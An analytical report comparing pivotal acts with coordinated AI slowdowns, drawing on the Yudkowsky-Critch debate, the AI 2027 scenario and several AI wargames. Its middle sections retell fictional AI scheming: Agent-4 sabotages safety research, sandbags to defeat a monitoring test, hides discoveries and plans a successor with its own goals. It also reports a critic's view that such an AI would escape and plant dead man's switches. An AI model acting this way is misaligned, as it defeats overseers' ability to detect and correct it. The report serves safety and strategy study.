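# Slowdown scenarios and wargames as tests of alternatives to a pivotal act

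## Pivotal acts, and what an alternative would have to achieve

A pivotal act is a deliberate use of powerful AI that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that researches AI alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. The usual example is using an AI to destroy the chips that everyone else would need to train their own. Many people who object to this hope instead for a coordinated slowdown, in which the leading companies and states agree to hold back development until the technology is safe.

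Rival powers have never attempted such a slowdown, so the closest thing to evidence comes from written scenarios and wargames. The best-known scenario is AI 2027, a forecast released in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI systems take over AI research. In one ending the race continues, and in the other the leader slows down. Whether a slowdown could replace a pivotal act depends on what the act was supposed to accomplish.

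### What counts as a pivotal act

The standard definition comes from *Pivotal act*, a 2015 entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia where Yudkowsky set out much of the vocabulary of alignment. It defines a pivotal act as an action that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". The time span is so extreme because Arbital treats the term as "guarded", meaning that readers should resist stretching it. Otherwise, people whose favourite project turns out to matter less than they had hoped will be tempted to argue that it still counts through some long chain of effects. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not count, because the race to build AI would continue as before.

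Arbital explains the threshold for a pivotal act with a deck of cards. Red aces are good superintelligences, black aces are fatal ones, and the dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and a card that slows the dealing by 1% is not pivotal either.

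Sabotage is one of several ways to meet this threshold. Another of Arbital's examples is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. At that rate a century of thought takes less than four days, so the researchers could work on alignment without hurry while little changed in the rest of the world. Making some humans much more intelligent would also qualify, as would an AI that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally for a limited time and with tolerable collateral damage.

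The word "pivotal" originally covered disasters as well as rescues. In late 2021 researchers narrowed it to good events because they kept needing a word for those alone, and a world-destroying event is now called an "existential catastrophe". Raemon (2022), in the LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, complained that people were applying the term to anything that delays AI by a few years or decades. The same objection would apply to calling a slowdown pivotal merely because it delays AI. Yet Arbital lists a "unified world government with powerful monitoring regime" for dangerous technologies as a borderline case, so a strictly enforced international slowdown would come close to being a pivotal act, even though it is meant as an alternative to one.

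### The argument that nothing weaker will do

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives the case for needing a pivotal act. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system at or above human level across most intellectual work. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Soon after one developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, others can too.
2. Sooner or later one of them will, unless something stops them.
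3. A developer who builds only weak, safe systems does not stop them.
4. Stopping them takes abilities that humans do not now have.
5. An AI with those abilities is not safe merely through being weak.
6. So the first developer has to get a dangerous system to do one very large thing safely.

Yudkowsky says that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five other actors can too. Suitable chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so weaker actors with smaller shares of the world's computing power gain the same ability over time. If all the large actors refrain together, they only postpone the deadline, unless all progress in hardware and software stops worldwide. He offers no derivation for the two years or the five actors, but the argument barely depends on them, since the conclusion would be the same with ten years instead of two. It does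 depend on at least one of these actors going ahead, and in 2022 he pointed to Facebook AI Research, whose leaders, he wrote, vocally disdained all talk of AGI safety.

He argues that building only safe systems is not enough. A sponge is very safe, but building one does not prevent Facebook from destroying the world six months later.

Yudkowsky's central claim is that there are no "pivotal weak acts", tasks that a harmless AI could perform and that would stop every other AI project. Humans have not already done such a task, he argues, because other actors of roughly equal ability do not want to be stopped. To get past them, a developer must use a system that can do what its operators could not work out how to do. No such system is "passively safe", his term for one that does no harm because it lacks the ability. He compares it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as someone actively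 maintains the design. Trial and error would not work either. A developer could not make a thousand failed attempts to burn all the world's GPUs (the graphics processors on which AI runs), because people would notice.

Yudkowsky gives "burn all GPUs" as an example of a pivotal act, but he does not advocate it. He uses it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would take, and says that every pivotal act he knows of is something people won't discuss politely.

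Part of this argument is a report that nobody has found a weak pivotal act, which is modest evidence that none exists. The dilemma is a stronger argument, but it assumes that rivals will keep opposing a stop. An AI needs superhuman ability to stop rivals against their will, but if they could come to want a general stop, much less ability would be enough.

### Critch's reply, and the answers to it

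Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, challenged the argument at about this point. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) he agreed that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the first group to build it safely lets others continue, one of them will probably build it unsafely. But he proposed changing "the group allows" to "the world allows". With that change, it no longer follows that the first group should destroy everyone else's hardware. A company on its way to AGI will produce other startling capabilities first. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, which gives those outsiders a reason to regulate.

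Critch also argued that planning a pivotal act makes the world more dangerous even if the act never happens. A laboratory that intends to shut down its competitors by force has to hire people who can tolerate an adversarial stance toward the rest of the world, and neighbouring institutions will not want to work with them. As the team grows and people come and go, its members start to suspect one another of losing commitment to the plan. Once they hold a powerful technology, they feel pressure to use it before a competitor can defend itself. Staff who leave carry the intention to other companies, which then fear for their own physical safety and race harder. He thought humanity should have the means to destroy hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI leaked onto the internet, but he objected to AGI developers building them.

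Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch called the alternative a pivotal process, in which many institutions each do a part to reach the same result as a pivotal act. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in their own jurisdictions. Critch quoted the passage on weak acts with approval but drew the opposite conclusion: since any act strong enough to work is unsafe, no single actor should attempt one. He thought a process was safer and more practical to aim for, though he did not predict that one would succeed.

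Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and how sure anyone could be that the resulting regime would stay friendly to its citizens. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, whereas Critch's version sounded milder because it was vague. The criticism is fair, since Critch had expressly set aside whether the immune system would work. Another commenter saw problems with the detector alone. An imprecise detector would shut down everybody's computers if it fired quickly and miss rogue AI if it fired slowly. A precise one would have to be right from the start if nobody updated it, and if engineers kept updating it, every update would give an attacker a way in. A participant with a career in hardware and software systems thought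 isolated machines and human review could contain much of the hacking risk, but doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" was something a machine could look for.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI took a different view in the same discussion. He would accept a process if it turned out to be the option most likely to work, but he would not restrict the search to processes. He expected that something local and discrete would prove necessary, and he worried that adding actors and layers would obscure the step that success depends on and slow down the most careful projects. He also distinguished making an actor less likely to cause harm from making the world safer. When the US drug regulator blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the risk of harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing caused far more harm. Likewise, a laboratory that renounces pivotal acts is less likely to cause a catastrophe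 itself, but may not make one less likely overall.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in the LessWrong discussion of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without arguing that it is harder than getting all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act separately from the intentions that must come before it, and that those intentions do damage of their own.

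This disagreement rests on an estimate of how persuadable others are. A commenter on Critch's April post observed that people who expect the United Nations or "humanity" to listen do not generally favour unilateral acts, while those who favour such acts are pessimistic about convincing anyone. Opinion on that question has moved toward Critch since 2022. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's own governance researchers Barnett and Scher, argues for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development everywhere, followed by an internationally coordinated halt. It rejects as unacceptably dangerous a US national project that would race to establish unilateral control over AI. The proposal is, in effect, the exception that Yudkowsky had allowed for in passing. Developers have shifted too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*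 (2026) describes executives and researchers who say they cannot safely slow down on their own and who urge governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. However, it is easier to want restraint for everyone than to accept it first, and none of this shows whether states would agree on terms.

### Decisive advantage

An actor who means to shut down everyone else's AI needs power over everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Here, "decisive advantage" means a lead in AI large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) proposes a stricter test, which requires the holder to have an effective countermeasure to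 every possible move by its opponents. The advantage also depends on circumstances. As the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. The advantage therefore shrinks as rivals improve.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explicitly connects a decisive advantage to pivotal acts, since its holder could forcibly stop all other AI programmes by threat or war. The two ideas are still distinct. A state might hold the advantage and never use it, and a project that made humans much more intelligent could be pivotal without dominating anybody. In the multipolar future that *Scenarios and branch points* describes, treaties or other outside forces restrain AI systems before any of them gains a decisive advantage, but a later shift in power can still give someone that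 advantage. If a slowdown lasts only because one party could crush the others, that party still has the power that a pivotal act requires.

### Five conditions for a substitute

Here, a substitute is a plan that would provide the same protection as a pivotal act without one actor imposing it. This report derives five conditions that a substitute should meet from the dispute between Yudkowsky and Critch, though neither of them gives this list.

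1. Coverage: it binds every actor able to build dangerous AI.
2. Duration: it lasts as long as the safety work needs.
3. Incentives: the actors have reason to join and to stay.
4. Checkable AI: it relies on no AI system that people cannot check.
5. No unchecked ruler: it gives nobody unchecked control.

If other developers will catch up with the leaders, an alternative has to cover them too. Yudkowsky says that if Facebook were stopped, an open-source collaboration would destroy the world a year later. The number of actors to cover grows as chips and algorithms improve, so an agreement between the two leading developers might be enough when they sign it but fail five years later, even if both comply.

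Replies to Raemon's post described two ways a delay can count as pivotal. It can last however long the work takes, or it can have a fixed length and come with a second plan that needs only that much time. For example, six years of survival after AGI arrives would be enough if some plan needed only that long to secure a good future. People who called a mere delay pivotal had usually left out the second plan, and Raemon reports that they hadn't realized this until he raised it with them. Barnett and Scher think the necessary research could take decades, which is far longer than most governments plan ahead.

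A pivotal act needs nobody's consent, so it doesn't have to give anyone an incentive to cooperate. Providing that incentive is perhaps the hardest of the five requirements for a substitute. Each party must expect to do better inside the arrangement than outside it, and must still expect this after a change of government or a technical breakthrough. Force can supply part of the incentive, but the more force it takes to keep reluctant countries in, the more Yudkowsky's questions about the emitters apply.

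A slowdown doesn't require anyone to build the GPU-burner, but it avoids the problem of checkable AI only if humans do all the work. Many plans use the pause to have advanced AI carry out the safety research, or use AI to help detect cheating. Wherever a plan gives an AI a task that people could not do themselves, the argument about weak acts still applies in full, and the system is either too weak to be useful or strong enough to need checking. Plans that rely on human researchers alone avoid this but need a longer slowdown, which is harder to achieve.

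The demand that nobody gain unchecked control comes from concern about who holds the AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, quoted in *The three main doctrines*, warn that a few company executives or government officials could end up with the capabilities needed for a coup, or in the extreme, a single person commanding millions of superintelligent systems. A body strong enough to police every data centre on Earth might itself become such a ruler. Bostrom calls the end point a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. That agency could be a treaty organisation or a dictator.

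Not everyone would accept this condition. Yudkowsky sets the bar at survival. He writes that he would take an AGI which performs a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". By that standard, a plan that ends in tyranny but leaves people alive has succeeded at what mattered. Barnett and Scher count authoritarian lock-in among the catastrophes to avoid, alongside extinction and great-power war. They rate the coordinated halt low for loss of control, misuse and war but middling for lock-in, and the US national project high for loss of control, war and lock-in. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they show that even advocates of a halt think it carries some risk of lock-in. The condition is listed separately because a plan can satisfy the other four and fail this one, and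 so that readers who care only about survival can strike it out and see how the verdict changes.

### Scenario scrutiny

Almost any plan can appear to meet these conditions when it is described in only a paragraph. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a plan by trying to write, step by step, a plausible story in which it makes the world better.

Two questions drive the writing. The first, "what happens next?", tests whether a plan covers what follows its stated goal. Many strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the essayist Gwern asks what the winner would do with the year of supremacy that followed: hack the Chinese programmes, lobby for air strikes, license the technology to Beijing, or do nothing and enjoy the growth until the rival systems arrive. Someone who cannot answer wants to win but has no plan for winning. Yudkowsky's questions about the emitters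 tested Critch's immune system in the same way. Similar questions apply to a pivotal act, since somebody has to govern the world after the GPUs burn.

The other question is whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. A story in which two states sign a pause and neither cheats, although either would gain by it, fails this test unless the writer can explain why they comply. In one of the AI Futures Project's own stories, the writers wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. They then saw that a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. The exercise changed what they thought governments should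 do now.

The method has limits, most of which its proponents acknowledge. Passing the test is necessary but far from sufficient. Detail also inflates confidence, because people rate an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic, and a writer who has worked through a scenario month by month can imagine it very easily. A scenario also follows only one path and does not show which steps are well supported and which are guesses. One reader objected that the equilibrium question assumes leaders who pursue their country's interests, and offered American tariffs and export controls under Donald Trump as counterexamples. The method allows for actors who behave suboptimally if the scenario explains why, but the objection applies especially to a slowdown that depends on the decisions of two or three heads of state.

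AI 2027 was a forecast. Its writers planned a separate scenario to recommend how the US government should act, so they did not intend the slowdown ending as a proposed alternative to a pivotal act. But the ending is specific about who does what and when, so readers can examine what the slowdown relies on at each step.

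## How the slowdown ending of AI 2027 reaches its good outcome

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a single story up to October 2027, then gives it two endings. OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect that Agent-4, the company's newest AI, is working against them, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, and people stay in control.

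The good outcome also depends on the nine-month chain of events that the vote sets off, and most of the later events have nothing to do with slowing down. The table sorts the events by cause. Its speeds are progress multipliers, so 20x means that research on algorithms runs twenty times as fast as it would without AI help.

| When | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | OpenBrain catches Agent-4 sabotaging safety research | Technical success, luck |
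| October 2027 | The committee votes 6–4 to slow down | Decision |
| October 2027 | Researchers expose Agent-4's lies and shut it down | Technical success |
| October 2027 | OpenBrain falls back on the weaker Safer-1 (20x against 70x) | Decision, technical success |
| November 2027 | The President raises OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10% | Use of power |
| December 2027 | Talks with China fail, but China does not go to war | Luck |
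| January 2028 | OpenBrain builds Safer-2, which has the goals its builders intended | Technical success |
| February 2028 | The US regains the lead (200x against 150x) and the President chooses to race | Use of power |
| April 2028 | OpenBrain builds Safer-4, a superintelligence | Technical success |
| July 2028 | American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty | Technical success, use of power |

### Catching Agent-4

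By September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed, and each copy is better at AI research than any person. Training taught the model to succeed at difficult tasks, but it rewarded honesty reliably only where OpenBrain could check the answers. Agent-4 has developed its own goals and intends to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve them instead of OpenBrain's.

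Agent-3, the previous model, helps to monitor Agent-4 and finds that adding random noise to copies of it makes them better at some safety tasks, as if they had been trying to do them badly. Probes that read Agent-4's internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and takeover during unrelated work. Neither clue is proof, since the probes also raise false alarms. The noise test works partly by luck. Agent-4 had foreseen it and underperformed on some other tasks as well, to spoil the comparison, but guessed wrong about which tasks the test would use.

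Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a note that they find it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4, which is already somewhat superhuman at coding and AI research. They do not know how much effort or expertise a real company would put into trying to catch it, and they suspect that an AI might need very little sabotage to get the successor it wants.

Somebody then leaks the safety team's warning to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. Worried about the AI and about OpenBrain's power, the White House puts officials on a joint Oversight Committee with the company's leaders. All of this happens in both endings, so detection and a public scandal are not enough to save anyone in this story. OpenBrain's CEO proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.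 In the race ending, the committee settles for quick fixes much like these.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down before anyone has proof that Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory its copies used to communicate, so they have to message each other in English. The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five. They isolate frozen copies of the model from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its research. The copies contradict one another because they can no longer agree on a cover story. The researchers learn that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to interpret the inner workings of neural networks and had hidden this from them, though they could have used the discovery to correct it. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down after learning this.

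A committee that demanded proof before slowing down would probably never have received it, because the proof came from measures that OpenBrain took only after the vote. The ending therefore depends on six people giving up part of a two-month lead over China on circumstantial evidence.

### A detour of about three months

OpenBrain's replacement model, Safer-1, reasons in readable English, so its overseers can catch it plotting even though its goals are still wrong. The company trains it with Agent-4's help because research now moves too fast for people to keep up unaided. This is risky, but OpenBrain thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control, and in the story it does.

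With Safer-1, OpenBrain's research multiplier falls from 70x to 20x, but a month of work still yields more than a year and a half of ordinary progress in algorithms. The multiplier had been 25x in August, so the slowdown sets research speed back by only about two months, and AI research never stops. By January 2028 Safer-2 performs about as well as Agent-4 did in October, and in April Safer-4 surpasses the best humans in every field. Some of OpenBrain's staff beg for more time before the company moves on to still more capable designs, but they don't get it because DeepCent is too close behind.

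The slowdown can be this short only because AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that hundreds of top researchers would need many years to do the same work without AI help, and Barnett and Scher think it could take decades. In the ending, the builders save that time by giving the work to Safer-1, a model they know is misaligned.

DeepCent does not slow down. It was two months behind OpenBrain when the committee voted, and it catches up by December. OpenBrain expects this and looks for a way to protect its position. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their chips. The sale raises OpenBrain's compute from twice DeepCent's to five times as much.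 The United States has 70% of the world's compute, but the 20% outside OpenBrain is scattered in small clusters or runs systems that are hard to interrupt.

American officials had drawn up this plan in August to stay ahead of China, alongside a last-resort plan for military strikes on Chinese data centres. The slowdown thus depends on a measure the government designed for racing, and on the rival companies' leaders giving in. The leaders bring no lawsuits and accept token payments, and in return they get places in the merged company. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in the scenario's notes that if the leaders resisted, the takeover would be "a huge political and legal nightmare".

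This measure solves the problem of coverage inside the United States, where no other large developer can overtake OpenBrain any more, but not abroad. The result looks a lot like the national project that Barnett and Scher reject, because ten to twenty executives and officials control the leading AI. Several of them daydream about using it to take over the world. None of them tries, some because of their conscience and others because they fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them.

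### Why nobody signs a treaty before superintelligence

In December 2027 the United States and China have AIs of similar ability, but China expects to lose the race because it has fewer chips. DeepSeek, a real Chinese company, once made up for a chip shortage with its researchers' clever ideas. Now AIs do all the research on both sides, and the side with more chips can run more of them. China's leaders want both countries to slow down and are considering war if the United States refuses.

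Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international research project and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Engineers in both countries have already been working on technology to enforce an agreement and believe it could work. Their governments are less sure that it would detect cheating, and neither wants to look weak. The two governments reach no agreement. The United States tightens its export controls and requires every chip to carry hardware that reports its location.

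This is the closest the story comes to a coordinated slowdown. China also wants one in the race ending. It offers unprecedented concessions in November 2027, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning. In both endings, the country that expects to win has little reason to agree to a pause when one would be most useful. The transfer of chips to OpenBrain protects the company during its detour, but it probably makes this problem worse by giving Washington more to gain from holding out. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not draw this connection, and attribute the failure to pride and distrust.

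China's leaders also suspect that DeepCent's model is misaligned, as Agent-4 was. They could respond as OpenBrain did, but they have no spare compute to catch up afterwards. Partly out of wishful thinking, they choose a safety method that is supposed to take little time, and the method fails.

By February 2028 OpenBrain's compute has given it a narrow lead, and American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40%. The President asks Safer-3 what to do next, and it warns that the United States would lose if it held back its AI while China deployed its own. He could race until the United States is able to crush China militarily or bring down its government from within. Or he could make a deal, which would lower the risk of war and leave more time to guard against losing control of later AIs. He chooses to race, a strategy the scenario calls "We win, they lose". He hopes that China will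 not fight, and that if it does, he can make a deal before the war turns nuclear.

From here the slowdown ending looks much like the race ending. In both, the US and China build robot factories and new weapons, leaders rely on advice from their AIs, and AIs write most of the tests that are supposed to show they are safe. The two sides' AIs work out the treaty in July 2028, three months after Safer-4. In the race ending, the American and Chinese AIs arrange a similar deal in 2029 and use it to take over. The decisive difference is that the American AI in the slowdown ending has the goals its builders intended. OpenBrain's detour makes that possible, and the treaty comes too late to contribute to it.

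### How the writers regard the ending

According to the introduction to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the writers produced the race ending by working forward period by period, without aiming at any particular result. It then took them several attempts to write a more hopeful ending from roughly the same starting point. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the slowdown ending was harder to write because they were steering a "rather difficult situation" towards a good result.

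According to an appendix, the slowdown ending was an attempt to find the events that would most likely leave humans in control, starting from the October crisis. It therefore describes how people would probably keep control, assuming they do. That path could still be very unlikely, so the ending doesn't estimate how often a slowdown would succeed.

Kokotajlo and colleagues endorse the committee's decision to slow down rather than race, but they don't offer the slowdown ending as advice, and they reject many of the other choices in both endings. They admit that it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, and they describe its good outcome as the product of luck, rude awakenings, hard technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They included it partly because some companies, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seemed to be aiming for something similar, and they wanted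 those companies to spell out their idea of success.

The scenario's dates are also uncertain. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note saying that 2027 was the writers' most likely year for AGI when they published, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought the progress they describe for 2027 could run up to five times faster or slower. Progress five times faster would have left the committee very little time to meet, while at a fifth of the speed three months would become fifteen and the December talks might have had a better chance.

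### Does the ending need too much luck?

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, finds much of the race ending believable, but he writes in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that he does not take the slowdown path very seriously and expects it to fail almost at once. He argues that an AI as capable as Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and would know that a committee might shut it down. He thinks it would escape from its data centre as a precaution and set up dead man's switches that would go off if OpenBrain tried to stop it. If a scandal broke, it could campaign for legal personhood, and countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might gladly host it in return for its services.

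Kokotajlo and colleagues thought an escape was possible but not the most likely course, because somebody would eventually notice, while an AI that stayed and kept its owners' trust would get to design its successor. They also listed reasons why they might be wrong, including that an AI may find it hard to pass on its goals. Their argument is reasonable for September, when nobody yet suspects Agent-4, but much weaker for October. By then the newspapers have reported that the AI may be dangerous and the committee is debating whether to stop using it, so it can no longer count on designing Agent-5. The slowdown ending therefore depends on Agent-4 not escaping in October, when it has the most reason to and, because it still runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, may be best able to.

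Harms also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously. Both are used to leading people, and he expects them to ask for better oversight of the AI they have when they need a different kind of AI. He does not hold this view firmly, and his doubt is partly answered by the public anger and fear of OpenBrain's power that push the committee towards slowing down, so that its members need not fully accept the technical argument. In the race ending, though, the committee does almost exactly what Harms predicts.

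Harms also complains more broadly that the story makes people too good at coordinating. He says a side that goes back to a weaker model will fall behind its rival, and that if both sides pause, people who want faster progress will take models to other countries and start again there. He thinks only a global moratorium would be likely to work, and that even this would be extremely hard to achieve. Part of this happens in the scenario, where DeepCent catches up while OpenBrain retrains, and OpenBrain pulls ahead again only because of the chips it took over from other companies. His worry about a mutual pause goes untested because the two countries never try one. He sees the same optimism in the 2028 American election, where the rival candidates get equal access to superhuman advice. He would expect Trump to seek a third term, after which either the resulting split would end the cooperation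 or the AIs would get Trump re-elected.

It is also unclear whether any company would have a large enough lead to slow down. Harms objected to treating OpenBrain as a clear front-runner when the real companies are close together and ideas spread through job changes, publications, espionage and conversations at parties. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, partly agreed in the LessWrong discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He had come to think the race was closer than he had realised, though he still found it reasonable to expect one company to be a couple of months ahead in a few years. If the lead were two weeks instead of two months, slowing down would mean falling behind, and it would be harder to find six committee votes for it.

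Both endings are improbable because they are so detailed. But many details of the race ending could change without affecting the outcome much, because it mostly requires people to keep doing what they were already doing. If nobody catches Agent-4, or if OpenBrain catches it and the committee does nothing, the result is much the same. The slowdown ending needs several things to go right in sequence. Some of them have substitutes, since another employee could leak the memo and the committee could vote a few weeks later. But there is no substitute for Safer-2 being aligned. If it had only appeared to share its builders' goals, OpenBrain would still have built a misaligned superintelligence, after a three-month delay.

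Harms's criticism is therefore largely right as a judgement of how likely the ending is, and the writers concede much of it in their own disclaimers. Neither side gives a figure for that likelihood. The AI Futures Project says about 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario. Harms wanted to know how the outcomes were distributed and encouraged Kokotajlo to compile statistics from his notes on the games.

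## What the wargames show about slowing down

People can play a wargame many times from the same starting point to see where it leads, which they can't do with a written scenario. In a tabletop exercise, participants play governments, companies and sometimes AI systems, and a facilitator usually decides the results of their moves. A slowdown has to hold up against players who would gain by breaking it. This is a harder test than scenario scrutiny, where one writer decides what everyone does.

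Three sets of exercises bear on the question. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which grew out of role-play sessions at Oxford and Cambridge. The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. RAND, an American policy research organisation, had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times in its Day After AGI series by October 2025, for more than 1,400 player-hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven.

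| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project | Day After AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Usually 8–12, in four teams | 8–14, one of them as the AI | 10–16, all as senior US officials |
| Length | About four and a half hours on average | Four hours | Two hours |
| AI progress | Depends on the teams' research | Keeps to the pace of AI 2027 | Part of the written scenario |
| AI goals | Dice decide at the end whether the AI is safe | Dice set them at the start | Part of the written scenario |
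| Who judges moves | Facilitator, with dice | Facilitator | Nobody, since players only give advice |

### Intelligence Rising: few agreements, and frequent cheating

Two of the four teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team picks any two policy actions its players can think of and divides its research effort among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances make others possible. Teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then works out the results using dice and a running score of each team's money and its military, cyber and "soft" power.

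Radically transformative AI, the designers' name for systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top of the tree. A team that deploys such a system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. Several teams often reach this level on the final turn, and one unsafe system ruins the ending for everyone, which builds the condition of coverage into the game.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had worked on verification. Usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity cheated. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI capabilities until all the safety research is complete, then secretly keeps advancing them. Talks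 held under time pressure near the end of a game usually failed, and hasty agreements often collapsed into cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes.

No team held back a finished system because it might be unsafe. Facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game, and many players already knew about AI safety. The companies spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, but put most of their own research into capabilities until the last moment.

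Players did better when they stopped earlier. Those who paused before anyone reached AGI often avoided a catastrophe, which the facilitators attribute to having more time to check that the AI was safe. They admit that such caution may be less realistic. The pause may also have helped less than they think, because players cooperative enough to agree on one were probably also less likely to start a war.

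These results count against the timing of AI 2027's slowdown ending, in which the committee votes to slow down when Agent-4 is already running and is OpenBrain's most valuable asset. The comparison is imperfect because the committee has evidence of sabotage and a public scandal to deal with, while a team in the game may know only that its system could turn out badly. Still, the ending depends on a kind of restraint that no team showed in 43 games.

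In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. The facilitators came to think a runner-up will feel justified in doing this because it expects the winner's AI to end its independence. They now consider it critical to guarantee each state's autonomy when one country's AI is likely to dominate, and they have become more willing to see China win the race if Western states keep their autonomy. An agreement on who may build what would therefore not be enough to prevent conflict, since the weaker side also needs to know what will happen to it afterwards. The facilitators do not know how to make such a guarantee binding. China could promise to let Western states build their own systems, then break its word once it had the stronger AI. Preventing that would take unprecedented cooperation on each side's most sensitive technology.

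Slowdowns were also hard to sustain. Governments that took strong early action on safety sometimes turned to other goals later in the game. American elections that moved the presidency from a Democrat to a Republican usually damaged trust and existing agreements. This finding is weaker than it looks, because most of the games took place in Britain or elsewhere in Europe, and facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. In some games China blockaded or invaded Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. This slowed AI progress without stopping it, and reduced trust between the two sides.

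### One pause led by Washington, and one sought by Beijing

The AI Futures Project starts its exercise much later in the race, in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The group chose this moment because it is the last point in AI 2027 that feels to them at all like a robust prediction, and because they think major governments are unlikely to intervene before then. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

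Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* described one of these games in June 2025. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI, at a table with players acting as a US president and a chief of staff, and one man who represented the whole AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI grew more capable on AI 2027's schedule however the players changed their own plans. Adler rolled dice for his character's values and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. He noted that a real superintelligence would probably have had better plans than any of his.

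Most runs end with somebody building superintelligence. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. Sometimes the governments are so inattentive that the leading company ends up with the power. The AI Futures Project gives no tally of these outcomes, so Harms's question about how they were distributed can't be answered from its description. Its figures for how many runs informed AI 2027 also vary, from "more than a dozen" to about 25.

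Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has played in two games that tested a slowdown directly. One resembled Plan A, a later AI Futures scenario about an international agreement. The American leadership was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it found both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. Everyone else behaved as the players expected them to in real life, and the AIs won easily.

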